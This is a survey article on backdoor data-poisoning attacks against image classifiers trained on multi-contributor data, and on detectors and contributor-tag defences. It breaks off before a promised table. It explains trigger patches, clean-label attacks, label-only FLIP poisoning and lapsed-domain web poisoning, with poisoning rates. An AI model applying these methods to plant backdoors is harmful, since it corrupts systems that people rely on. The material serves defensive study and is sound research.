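# Contributor-aware defences against backdoor attacks on image classifiers trained on data from many sources

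## Backdoor attacks and training data from many contributors

A backdoor attack on an image classifier tampers with its training data. The trained classifier works normally on ordinary pictures, but when a picture contains a pattern the attacker chose in advance, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Contributor-aware defences are training methods that resist such attacks by using a record of who supplied each training image.

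### How an image classifier gets its data

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, for example "stop sign" or "80 km/h limit". Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the work that introduced backdoor poisoning, describe such a network as a function F that turns an image x into a list of probabilities, one for each class. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. What F does depends on its parameters Θ, often millions of numbers, and nobody sets those by hand. Developers collect training examples, each an image xᵢ with a label zᵢ, and run a search for the parameters that make the sum

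Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ)

as small as possible. The loss L measures how far the network's output lies from the label. Nothing in the sum records whether a label is true, or who supplied it. Afterwards the developers measure accuracy on images that they kept out of training.

The search needs many examples, and one organisation rarely produces them all. Some come from volunteers. Mapillary, a platform launched in 2013, accepts street photographs from anyone with its smartphone app. *StreetSurfaceVis* (2024) reports that Mapillary has about 170 million images of Germany alone, of very uneven quality. Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019) released 100,000 street-level images from around the world, with more than 300 classes of sign, in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*. People other than the photographers may label the images. For *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality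 for Quantity* (2024), crowds of gamers answered questions about the objects in one image collection, and professional annotators did the same for 3,957 images from the Mapillary sign data.

Institutions can also pool data they already hold, as several road agencies might do with their sign photographs. Other developers buy data or copy it from the web. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, list third-party vendors, web scraping and open datasets as ways for an attacker to introduce poisoned data. Web collections are the hardest to check. According to *BadCLIP++* (2026), open models often depend on huge sets of images with loosely matching text, which nobody can clean thoroughly. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) claims in its title that such attacks are feasible. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) agree in *Adversarial Machine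 Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that an adversary with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

A contributor, in what follows, is any person, organisation, account or web domain that supplies training images, labels or both.

### Backdoors and their neighbours

Data poisoning is any attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data. A backdoor attack is a form of data poisoning that aims to make the model behave normally except when a chosen pattern, called the trigger, is present. The trigger can be as simple as a small square of white pixels in a corner of the image. The class that the attacker wants the model to output when the trigger appears is called the target label. In the simplest version, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and changes their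 labels to the target label.

Two numbers measure how well a backdoor attack has worked. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger added that the model assigns to the target label, counting only images whose true class is not the target. Images from the target class are excluded because a correct classification, such as labelling a patched 80 km/h sign as an 80 km/h sign, is not evidence that the backdoor works. An attacker wants both numbers to be high, since a developer would discard a model that performed badly on ordinary images.

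Backdoor attacks differ from adversarial examples, although both can involve a sticker on a stop sign. An adversarial example is a test image that someone has altered so that a trained model misreads it, and the model's training data may be clean. Gu and colleagues treat such examples as bugs in a non-malicious model. An attacker who wants to fool a cleanly trained network has to find a sticker that the network happens to misread. A backdoor attacker can choose almost any sticker, even a yellow Post-it note, because the poisoned training data trains the network to respond to it. However, the backdoor attacker has to get the pattern into the dataset and later get it in front of the camera. Vassilev and colleagues identify backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test inputs.

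Other poisoning attacks are only meant to make the model worse. The simplest is label flipping, in which the attacker gives wrong labels to unaltered images. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares label flipping with a backdoor attack on 8,000 training images of handwritten digits. With clean data, a logistic regression model (a simple linear classifier) reached 90.05% accuracy. Random wrong labels on a tenth of the images lowered it to 85.90%. When the same share of the images instead carried a white three-by-three-pixel square and the label "0", clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 89.80%, and the attack success rate was 98.89%.

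So a developer who monitors accuracy has a fair chance of noticing the first attack but almost no chance of noticing the second. The contrast is less clear for other models. A random forest, which takes a vote over many decision trees, lost only 0.35 percentage points of accuracy to the same amount of mislabelled data, so the first attack was also hard to notice there, though it did hardly any harm. The backdoor succeeded on every triggered image. These are small models tested on easy images, but deep networks are no safer.

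### Five contributors and one yellow square

Suppose a company wants a classifier for 25 kinds of traffic sign and gathers 10,000 images from five contributors. A, B, C and D supply 2,250 each and E supplies 1,000. Assume for simplicity that every kind of sign is equally common in every contribution, so E starts with 40 images of each kind. E, the attacker, pastes a small yellow square onto all 1,000 of its images and labels every one "80 km/h", which is true for 40 of them and false for the other 960.

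| Contributor | Images | With yellow square | Labelled "80 km/h" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,250 | 0 | 90 |
| B | 2,250 | 0 | 90 |
| C | 2,250 | 0 | 90 |
| D | 2,250 | 0 | 90 |
| E | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pool | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,360 |

The company merges all the contributions and trains on the pool in the bottom row. In the pool, 4% of images without a yellow square have the label "80 km/h", compared with all images that have one. No example therefore contradicts the rule "yellow square means 80 km/h", and training strongly favours that rule because it allows a lower loss. If a network ignored the square and read every sign correctly, its output would differ from 960 of the 10,000 training labels, and each mismatch would add to the loss. A backdoored network, which reads the sign when there is no square and answers "80 km/h" when there is one, can fit all 10,000 labels.

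Suppose the company now tests its model on 2,500 new images, 100 of each kind of sign and none with a yellow square. The model gets 2,350 right, a clean accuracy of 94%. A network trained on honest data might score the same, because the two networks differ only in how they treat images with yellow squares. A larger or more varied clean test set would not help. To find the backdoor, the company would have to paste the right pattern onto the 2,400 images of signs other than "80 km/h", but it doesn't know the pattern, or even that there is one. If it did run that test, it might find that the model classifies 2,352 of those images as "80 km/h", an attack success rate of 98%.

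Testing on images from the pool itself is even more misleading. If the company sets aside 1,000 of them at random, about 100 will come from E, and 96 of those will have false labels. The backdoored network predicts nearly all of the false labels and again scores about 94%. A network without the backdoor that classifies E's signs correctly, with or without the square, is marked wrong on those 96 and scores about 85%, so a company relying on this test would choose the backdoored network.

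Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022) tested such an attack in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*. They split standard datasets among five contributors and gave the attacker 10% of the training images, all of which it patched and relabelled. A deep network trained on the pooled German traffic signs scored 93.50% on clean test images and 0.48% on triggered ones, averaged over five runs. Accuracy fell from 87.28% to 12.29% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and from 99.03% to 9.81% on handwritten digits. The triggered-image figures are accuracies, not attack success rates. The test sets still contained images of the target class, which a backdoored network labels correctly even when it is only responding to the trigger. These make up about a tenth of the images in a ten-class dataset, so a score near 10% means that the trigger caused errors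 on almost all the others.

E's attack is easy to notice, because anyone who counted labels in the pool would find 1,360 images of one sign and 360 of each of the others. Dawson and colleagues deliberately let their attackers use such conspicuous patterns because their defence does not try to detect triggers. A more careful attacker can poison fewer images with a less visible trigger.

### What a record of contributors adds

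Dawson and colleagues base their whole approach on the observation that an attacker who gets into the training data by contributing to it can't be the only contributor, since otherwise the attacker would have supplied the entire dataset. If there are several contributors, whoever collects the data can keep track of which examples came from whom.

The record can be as simple as a contributor tag, an arbitrary number that links each training example to its contributor without revealing anyone's name. In the merged pool, E's images are a tenth of the data, scattered among 9,000 from the other contributors. With tags, the company can sort the images into five groups, one per contributor. All of E's images are then in one group, and the other four groups contain no yellow squares. The tags don't indicate which group to distrust, but they confine the false association between square and label to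 a single group.

Research on backdoors has mostly ignored which contributor supplied each image, even when the attacker is explicitly a contributor. *SCR* (2026), a method for detecting poisoned images, assumes a malicious data contributor who alters some of its own images and, if the attack requires it, their labels. The defender receives a small set of examples known to be clean and one merged dataset, with no record of which images came from the same contributor.

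The observation guarantees one other contributor, not an honest majority, and with only two contributors a disagreement between them does not reveal which one lied. It also applies only to attackers who contribute data. Gu and colleagues were mainly concerned with a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network, and a firm that controls the whole training process has no need to pose as a contributor. Dawson and colleagues dismiss that scenario as unrealistic, arguing that such outsourcing is rare and that a provider caught cheating would ruin its reputation. That is too quick, since many developers start from models that strangers have trained. Contributor tags offer no defence when an attacker releases a poisoned model on a public platform, which *BadCLIP++* counts as one of its two practical routes of attack.

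Still, attackers have poisoned real systems by contributing data. Vassilev and colleagues describe three incidents: users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to a virus-sharing platform so that a detection service would misclassify it. None of these systems was an image classifier, but in each case the attackers supplied data through a channel open to them.

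Tags also take some care to define. If one party takes the photographs and another labels them, a single tag per example identifies only one of the two parties, and Zhao and colleagues cite a backdoor attack that works through labels alone. Dawson and colleagues call such tags standard for image databases but give no evidence of how widely collectors keep them.

In federated learning, a related field, each contributor trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to the model, called updates, to a central server. The server combines the updates into a shared model and sends it back for another round. The contributor-aware defences discussed here mainly concern cases where one organisation holds all the images and labels and can regroup them, withhold some of the labels or train on them as often as it likes.

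Once the data is collected and tagged, the company in the example has several options. It can train a separate model on each contributor's labels and have the models vote. Only E's model learns the false rule, so the other four outvote it. The company can also train a single model, weight each contributor, and reduce E's weight when E's examples conflict with a small set of trusted images. A less obvious option is to train one model whose internal representation of an image does not reveal who supplied it. In this dataset a yellow square identifies E as the contributor, so such a model has to disregard the square.

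The remaining use of the tags is to find the source of an attack after it has happened. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which starts from an attack noticed in a deployed model and works back to the training examples responsible for it. If those examples still have their tags, investigators can also trace them to contributor E.

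## How one contributor can plant a backdoor

Zhao and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by whether the attacker alters the labels, the images, or both. Contributors also differ in which of these they control. Someone who submits labelled images controls both, a photographer whose pictures other people label controls only the images, and a hired annotator controls only the labels. The owner of a web domain is a less familiar kind of contributor, who can change an image hosted there after someone else has listed it in a dataset.

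What the attacker controls also determines the trace the attack leaves in that contributor's data, and a contributor-aware defence has little other evidence to use.

All the attacks described here are researchers' experiments. None of these works reports a backdoor in an image classifier that people were actually using.

### Images and labels together

Contributor E's yellow square comes from an experiment by Gu and colleagues on photographs of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They added a square the size of a Post-it note to images of stop signs and labelled those images as speed limits. The trained network then classified 90.3% of patched stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it,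 and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. On handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner worked as the trigger.

This doesn't prove that a contributor could do the same, because the attacker in that study was the firm that trained the network. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change training settings, such as the size of each step, before the network would learn the backdoor, and a contributor has no access to those settings. Gu and colleagues also didn't look hard for the smallest poisoned share that works, and reported only that a tenth of the training set was enough for digits.

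In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a weaker attacker, an insider on a data-collection team who can add a few examples to the training set but never sees the rest of it and does not know what kind of network the company will train. The task was to recognise 1,283 people from about 600,000 video frames. The attacker pasted purple sunglasses onto 57 pictures of assorted faces and labelled them all as one target person. After ordinary training, the network identified around 90% of other faces with those sunglasses as the target. Its accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for an unpoisoned network.

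Those 57 images were about 0.01% of the training set, but the number needed depends heavily on the trigger. In one variant, the attacker made the glasses faint in the training images, so that a person would hardly notice them, and solid at test time. With 57 images, the purple sunglasses still worked more than 90% of the time, but a large pair of black-framed glasses worked 7.25% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 images, every pattern they tried in this variant worked more than 90% of the time. Real glasses on real people were less reliable. Five volunteers posed in a pair of ordinary sunglasses, and for two of them the attack succeeded in every photograph after 40 poisoned images. For the other three, it still failed in some photographs after 200.

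The same study also tested a narrower attack that used only five poisoned images. The attacker took one person's photograph, made five slightly noisy copies and labelled them as someone else. The network then misidentified that photograph, and new noisy copies of it, in all ten trials. This backdoor works only with that photograph and its near-copies, whereas the sunglasses were meant to work on anyone who wore them.

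In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the patch attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of general photographs, using a standard network and standard training. Poisoning about 75 of the 50,000 training images (0.15%) made the attack very effective.

This kind of attack leaves false labels and a repeated pattern in the training data, and neither is easy to find in a large pool. Chen and colleagues point out that counting labels reveals little when some people already have far more pictures than others. They also tried discarding the 5% of images furthest from the average image, but this removed none of the poisoned ones. Turner and colleagues had more success by looking for the false labels. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to find the training examples whose labels fitted worst. The 300 worst included about 20 of the 100 poisoned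 images, and a person who looked at these poisoned images could see that their labels were wrong.

Suppose 0.15% is also enough for the sign company's pool of 10,000 images. Contributor E would then have to poison only 15 of its 1,000 images. E's count of "80 km/h" labels would rise from 40 to 55, rather than to 1,000 as in the original example. All 15 signs with yellow squares and false labels would still be in E's contribution, but a check of E's label counts would probably miss them.

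### Images that keep their true labels

In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image has a label that a person would accept as correct. For instance, E could put yellow squares only on genuine 80 km/h signs. An inspector who compared signs with labels would find no mistakes, and E's label counts would be perfectly even.

Simply adding a patch to correctly labelled images hardly works as a backdoor attack. Turner and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, using each of the ten classes in turn as the target. Even when a quarter of the target class (1,250 images) carried the patch, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class.

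The reason is how a network learns from its errors. For each image, the network computes a score for every class and turns the scores into probabilities. With the most common loss, an image whose correct label has probability p adds −log p to the total loss, and training on it pulls that label's score up with strength 1 − p. Once the network recognises an 80 km/h sign from its digits and gives the label a probability of 0.99, the pull is only 0.01, and learning to use the yellow square would barely reduce the loss. If the sign is hard to read and the label has a probability of only 0.1, the pull is 0.9, ninety times as strong. Using the square is then the easiest way to reduce the loss, because it looks the same on every poisoned image.

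So the attacker wants poisoned images that people find easy and networks find hard. Turner and colleagues made them with small adversarial changes. They took a separate network and altered each image x, whose true label is y, to

x_adv = the x′ within distance ε of x that maximises L(x′, y),

and then added the trigger. The limit they chose on CIFAR-10 lets each colour value move by about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255, on average, and every altered image they inspected still looked like its label. With 75 such images, 1.5% of the target class, the attack passed 50% success for half of the classes. They also tried blending each image towards another class with a generative model, which worked less well.

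Their measurements during training support this account. The network's loss on the poisoned images stayed low with the trigger present, but was high throughout training when they removed it. The network had therefore never learned to recognise those images by their content. A little random noise strengthened the attack, but a lot weakened it by making the images too hard to recognise. Turner and colleagues think that an image without clear content teaches the network to use the trigger only when nothing else is visible. To misclassify a real stop sign at test time, the network must have learned to follow the trigger even when the rest of the image contradicts it.

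The trigger pattern can also be faint. The attack needed at least 300 images, or 6% of the target class and 0.6% of the dataset, when the trigger shifted pixel values by 16 out of 255 and was repeated in all four corners. The attacker could then use a fully visible version of the trigger at test time. If the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the visible one worked almost every time.

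Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, looked for images that were already hard to classify instead of changing what the images show. Their attacker is explicitly one of several suppliers and provides a single class, as might happen when each plant species in a dataset comes from a different country, or when each person supplies photographs of their own face. The attacker sees no other class and knows nothing about the network to be trained. It runs its images through a publicly available network, trained earlier on other pictures, which turns each image into a list of numbers. It then scores each image by its average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours in the class and puts the trigger on the images with the highest scores.

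On CIFAR-10, the attack's success depended heavily on which images the attacker patched. The attacker supplied all 5,000 images of one class and patched 500 of them, poisoning 10% of its own contribution and 1% of the dataset. The attack success rate was 45.01% when the attacker picked the 500 at random and 91.68% when it picked the oddest. Clean accuracy was about the same either way.

The results on German traffic signs were much weaker. With a tenth of the target class patched, success rose from 5.80% to 10.91%, which would be of little use to an attacker. A wave-like pattern across the whole image reached 57.12%, but random selection had already reached 48.07%. This may be because the dataset has 43 classes of very unequal size, or because traffic signs don't much resemble the pictures on which the public network was trained. Attacking a sign classifier seems harder for a supplier who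 has to label images correctly than for one who can mislabel them. The mislabelling attack of Dawson and colleagues broke a sign classifier almost completely, though it used far more poisoned images.

A clean-label attack leaves one trace in the contributor's data, a pattern that occurs in a single class and may be too faint for a person to see. A contributor who supplies only one class is harder to check, because its label count would be lopsided even if it were honest, and if no other contributor has pictures of that class, there are no honest examples to compare. However, the attacker has to leave some images of the target class without the trigger. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on every image of that class, the network came to rely on it completely and failed to recognise the class without it, which any test on clean images would expose.

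### Labels alone

An annotator can plant a backdoor by changing only labels, without altering any image or adding the trigger to the training data. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) shows this with an attack called FLIP, which gives clean images false labels chosen to push the network in the same direction as ordinary backdoor poison would.

The attacker first trains a private copy of the network on data with triggered images and false labels, and saves its parameters as it learns. Take one saved point, with parameters θₖ. A training step on the poisoned batch leads to θₖ₊₁. The attacker then replaces the triggered images in that batch with the clean originals, gives the batch adjustable labels, and takes a step from the same starting point. This leads to φₖ₊₁. FLIP adjusts the labels to reduce

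‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²,

which is the squared gap between the two destinations relative to the length of the poisoned step. If the value were zero at every step, a network trained on clean images with these labels would end up identical to the backdoored one. In practice it only comes close. The adjustable labels are mixtures of classes, which an annotator cannot submit, so the attacker finally picks the images for which a wrong class has the largest lead over the right one and changes those labels outright.

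Changing 1,000 labels, 2% of CIFAR-10, made the network classify 99.4% of truck images as deer when a faint wave pattern covered the whole image. No training image contained this trigger. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.38% to 90.68%.

Jha and colleagues don't claim to explain why this works, but they suspect some intrinsic relationship between certain images and the trigger. They found that relabelling the trucks that look most like the trigger was hardly better than relabelling trucks at random. Both methods needed roughly ten times as many false labels as FLIP.

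The headline number also makes the attack look stronger than it was in other tests. It counts only triggered trucks, the class the attacker had prepared for, and the attack was weaker when the trigger had to work on every class. A trigger that altered three pixels reached only 21.2% with the same number of false labels. On VGG, a different kind of network, the wave pattern reached 48.0%. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the result for the wave pattern with 1,500 false labels. With a corner patch, they got 32.4% in a single run, compared with 99.9% originally. However, their patch covered nine pixels, while Jha and colleagues had placed a patch of that size in each corner.

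Whether one annotator could carry out the attack matters more here. FLIP as published selects its targets from the whole training set, and Jha and colleagues describe a group of colluding annotators. When they let the attacker see only a random part of the images, the attack weakened more than it did when the attacker didn't know the network's design.

The false labels are also more concentrated than a total of 2% or 3% suggests. Of the 1,500 that Dey and Islam counted in the truck-to-deer attack, 1,297 were on trucks, about a quarter of all the trucks in the dataset. An annotator with a random fifth of CIFAR-10 would see about 1,000 trucks, too few to make that many changes. A smaller attack with the same concentration would still mean mislabelling most of the trucks in the batch. If the company compared annotators, one who kept labelling trucks as deer would stand out at once, though one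 who kept labelling dogs as cats would be easier to excuse.

The attack therefore leaves wrong labels that mostly involve one pair of classes, and no visible sign in the images. If the company's tags record only who took each picture, the false labels are spread over every group, so each photographer looks slightly careless.

Labels can also come from a model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a new "student" network on clean images, using the outputs of an older "teacher" network as labels. Developers had regarded this as a way to remove backdoors. In an experiment by Jha and colleagues, the teacher responded to its trigger 99.9% of the time and the student only 0.2% of the time. But when they used a version of FLIP to design the teacher's outputs, the backdoor carried over to the student. Whoever supplies the teacher is therefore also a contributor, and probably the project's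 only supplier of labels.

### Poisoned shares of the pool and of one contribution

Most of these studies report how much of the whole dataset the attacker poisoned, but the fraction of the attacker's own data that is poisoned matters more for a contributor-aware defence. The table shows this fraction for one successful attack of each kind on CIFAR-10, assuming that five contributors supplied 10,000 examples each. The exception is the attack that selects hard images, where the attacker is assumed to supply one whole class of 5,000.

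| What the attacker does | Poisoned examples | Share of the pool | Share of the attacker's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a patch and changes the label | 75 | 0.15% | 0.75% |
| Alters images to make them hard, keeps labels | 300 | 0.6% | 3% |
| Picks out hard images, keeps labels | 500 | 1% | 10% |
| Changes labels only | 1,000 | 2% | 10% |

The figures in the last column are calculated. Nobody ran these attacks with the data divided in this way, and the last row doesn't account for the shortage of trucks. The rows still show that the less the attacker controls, the more examples it has to poison, so the attacks whose individual examples look most innocent tend to take up more of a contribution. The 300 images in the second row would also all belong to one class and make up 30% of the contributor's images in that class.

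An attacker has some freedom to choose what share of its contribution is poisoned. Chen and colleagues' insider could submit only the 57 sunglasses pictures, so that the whole contribution is poisoned, or mix them with 5,700 honest ones. Adding honest pictures takes some effort but no special skill. It also makes the contributor look better on any test of its data as a whole, such as how well its labels agree with everyone else's.

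This is a reason to be cautious about experiments like Dawson and colleagues', in which the malicious contributor poisons all of their data. If E poisons 15 images out of 1,000, a defence that judges each contributor's data as a whole has far less evidence of the attack.

### Web domains as contributors

Many of the largest image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and developers have to download the images themselves. Years may pass between the making of the list and the download. In that time, some owners let their domain registrations lapse, and anyone can then buy the domains and put different images at the old addresses.

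In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues calculated that 60 dollars would have bought an attacker enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists with hundreds of millions of entries. For LAION-400M, that comes to about 40,000 images. This share is close to the 0.01% that sufficed for the sunglasses attack, but the comparison is loose because developers use these lists mainly to train models that match images with text, not classifiers with a fixed set of classes.

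The buyer of a domain controls its images but not their captions, which are already in the published list. The attack therefore resembles a clean-label attack, except that the attacker can make a caption false by replacing its image with one that does not match. The number of captions stays the same, but the images from that domain change. They may all share a pattern, and some may no longer fit their captions.

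Carlini and colleagues proposed that whoever compiles the list also publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one pixel does. Developers would recompute the code after downloading and discard any picture whose code doesn't match the published one.

This stops a later buyer from swapping images, but it also discards honest images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures for ordinary reasons. A more tolerant comparison that accepted small changes could let a small trigger through. The check confirms only that a picture is the one the compiler saw, so an image that the domain's owner poisoned before the list was made would still pass.

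Every address in these lists includes its domain, which a contributor-aware defence can use as the contributor tag. This tag doesn't identify the domain's owner, however, and one buyer can own many domains.

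## Defences that ignore who supplied the data

Most backdoor research uses contributor-blind methods, which treat the training data as one pool and aim to find every poisoned image from the images and labels alone. A company that could do this would not need contributor tags.

There is a good case for blind methods. They can clean a dataset collected years ago without contributor tags. Because they judge each image separately, an attacker gains little by hiding 15 poisoned images among 985 honest ones, and nothing by spreading the poison over ten accounts. The company also doesn't have to assume that most contributors are honest. The best published detector now finds at least 98% of the poisoned images in every test its designers report. If that held against real attackers, the company wouldn't need to keep tags.

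### Outliers within a class

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, described a method that later detectors still build on. Suppose the pool contains 400 honest images labelled "80 km/h" and 15 images of other signs with a yellow square and the same label. A backdoored network gives all 415 the same answer, but it relies on the digits for the 400 and on the square for the 15. That difference is hard to find in the pixels, where honest photographs already vary a great deal. It is much clearer in the network's later layers, each of which turns an image into a list of numbers called its features. The method runs as follows:

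1. Train a network on the whole pool, poison included.
2. Take all the images with one label and record the features R(xᵢ) of each from a late layer.
3. Subtract the class average R̄ from each list and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
4. Find the matrix's top right singular vector v, the direction in which the features of this class vary most.
5. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², which is high if the image lies far from the average in that direction.
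6. Delete the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the defender thinks could be poisoned.
7. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network on what remains.

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average features of the clean and poisoned images, σ² a limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and ε the poisoned share of the class. If

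‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cut-off along v misses less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images and catches less than a fraction ε of the clean ones. For 15 poisoned images out of 415, the averages have to be about 13σ apart. If the same 15 were hidden among 5,000 honest images, the gap would have to be about 45σ. The method can still work when the gap is smaller, but a few poisoned images in a large class are clearly the hard case.

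On CIFAR-10, 250 mislabelled images with a small mark were enough to make a network misclassify close to 90% of marked test images. When Tran and colleagues added marked images of planes to the bird class, the top singular value, which measures spread in the direction in which the data vary most, rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second singular value rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. After they deleted the suspected images and retrained the network, its misclassification rate on marked images was within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data. However, the defender has to guess how many images are poisoned, and the method deletes images from every class, including those that nobody attacked.

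*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) tests it alongside two other methods from the same period, activation clustering and Neural Cleanse. Activation clustering checks whether the last-layer features of a class fall into two clusters and, if they do, deletes the smaller one before retraining. Neural Cleanse looks for the trigger by searching, for each class, for the smallest change that would make the network assign every image to that class. A class that needs a far smaller change than the median probably has a backdoor.

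STRIP tests images as they reach the trained model, rather than inspecting the training data. It blends each incoming image with several clean ones. If the model predicts the same class for every blend, the image probably contains a trigger, since predictions for a clean image would vary more between blends.

### Comparison with known examples

Clean images of one class differ for many reasons, such as rain, darkness or faded paint, and these differences can hide the effect of a trigger. *SCR* is meant to subtract them. The defender's trusted reference set has 30 clean images per class.

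The defender first trains a network on the suspect pool and uses it to compute features hᵢ for every image. For each image, SCR then finds the weighted average of same-class reference images that comes closest to those features. The weights αⱼ cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and a small penalty discourages putting all the weight on one reference image. A faded sign at dusk might come out as a mixture of a faded sign and a sign at dusk. What the mixture fails to explain is the residual,

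rᵢ = hᵢ − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ.

A large residual is weak evidence that an image is poisoned, because 30 reference images can't cover all the normal variation in clean images. SCR therefore looks for a group of images whose residuals point in the same direction. Within each class, it fits two groups of residuals, one centred on zero and the other on a shift u. It flags any class whose shift is far larger than the median across classes. In a flagged class, it deletes the images whose residuals lie unusually far in the direction of u, using a cut-off based on the reference images.

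The experiments cover twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). On average, SCR found 99.71%, 99.87% and 99.81% of the poisoned images on the three datasets. Its worst result was 98.20%, for a simple patch on CIFAR-10. On each dataset, each of the eight rival detectors missed more than a fifth of the poisoned images in at least one attack. Networks retrained after SCR's deletions had average attack success rates below 1%. When the data contained no poisoned images, SCR flagged no class and deleted nothing.

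It also deleted an average of 1.96% of the clean images on CIFAR-10, or nearly 1,000 images. These all came from flagged classes, so the class under attack can lose a noticeable part of its clean images. The reference set is a larger burden. Thirty images for each of the company's 25 kinds of sign would mean 750 trusted images for a pool of 10,000, and detection got worse with very small sets.

Checking such images is hard. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an earlier test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that kept their true labels. In the same research, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than guessing. A company would do better to photograph its own reference signs than to choose contributed images that look fine.

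Han and colleagues get by with fewer checked images by including some that are known to be poisoned. They assume untrusted public data and don't say whether the attacker is a contributor. On CIFAR-10, their defender starts with two clean images per class and two confirmed poisoned images, 22 in all. A separate network, trained on CIFAR-100 and therefore untouched by the poison, measures the similarity sim(i, j) between a training image i and each checked image j. The estimated chance that image i is poisoned is

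ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)),

where gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned checked image and 0 for a clean one, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE deletes image i if ĝᵢ is at least 0.5.

SAGE did very well against attacks without a trigger, which aim to get one particular test image misclassified. It found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and deleted fewer than 1,000 images in total. Its results against backdoors were weaker. The success rate of Narcissus, an attack with a specially optimised trigger, fell from 91.2% to 13.1%. Against three versions of the attack by Nguyen and colleagues that patches hard-to-classify images, success fell from about 90% or more to 27.2%, 46.2% and 34.0%. Clean accuracy stayed between 92.8% and 94.9%. Another detector, FLARE, reduced attack success further in all four cases, but clean accuracy fell to between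 46% and 55%, too low for the model to be useful.

SAGE can start only after someone has found some poisoned images. Without contributor tags, the company has to assume that the remaining poisoned images resemble the two it has confirmed. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this by making the poisoned images more varied, but they haven't tested such an attack. If the images were tagged, the company could start by searching the contributions that the two confirmed images came from.

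### Labels checked by a network that never saw them

All twelve attacks in the SCR experiments alter images. Dey and Islam studied defences against FLIP, which plants a backdoor by changing only labels. They suspected that many detectors struggle because they rely on a network trained on the false labels. By the end of training, that network groups dogs mislabelled as cats with the real cats, so the dogs no longer stand out.

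To test this, Dey and Islam kept the same check and changed only the network that supplied the features. The check finds each image's 20 nearest neighbours and counts how many have a different label. They measured the chance that a mislabelled image would look more suspicious than a correctly labelled one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For dogs labelled as cats, the score was 0.546 with features from the poisoned network and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public network that learned from images without labels. A network of the same type as the poisoned one reached 0.995 when they trained it on clean labels, so the false labels had evidently spoiled the poisoned network's features.

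Their best audit compares each image with the average features of every class and measures how much better another class fits than the labelled one. It needs no trusted images. In the truck-to-deer attack, the audit deleted 2,981 of 50,000 images, and the retrained network's attack success rate fell from 99.73% to 0.20%. SPECTRE, a more robust version of spectral signatures, reduced the rate to 0.97% but deleted 10,000 images. To find 90% of the false labels, the audit had to delete 69 correctly labelled images, while the original spectral signatures had to delete 11,145.

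The defence worked less well on more similar classes. When the attacker labelled dogs as cats, cats as dogs or cars as trucks, about 24% of triggered images still fooled the retrained network. An attacker who knew about the audit could also choose which labels to change, and in the dog-to-cat attack the audit then found only 1.4% of the changed labels. The result also might not carry over to other kinds of picture. DINOv2 already recognises CIFAR-10 images with 96.3% accuracy by comparing neighbours, and Dey and Islam warn that it might do much worse on medical scans or satellite images.

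### Several attackers at once

These experiments use one backdoor at a time, but a dataset open to many contributors may attract several attackers. Alex and colleagues put seven attacks into CIFAR-10 at once and six into the German traffic signs, each with its own trigger and target label. They poisoned about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images and about 10% of the traffic sign images. Undefended networks learned most of the backdoors and still scored 91.76% and 97.09% on clean images, respectively. The table shows average attack success rates.

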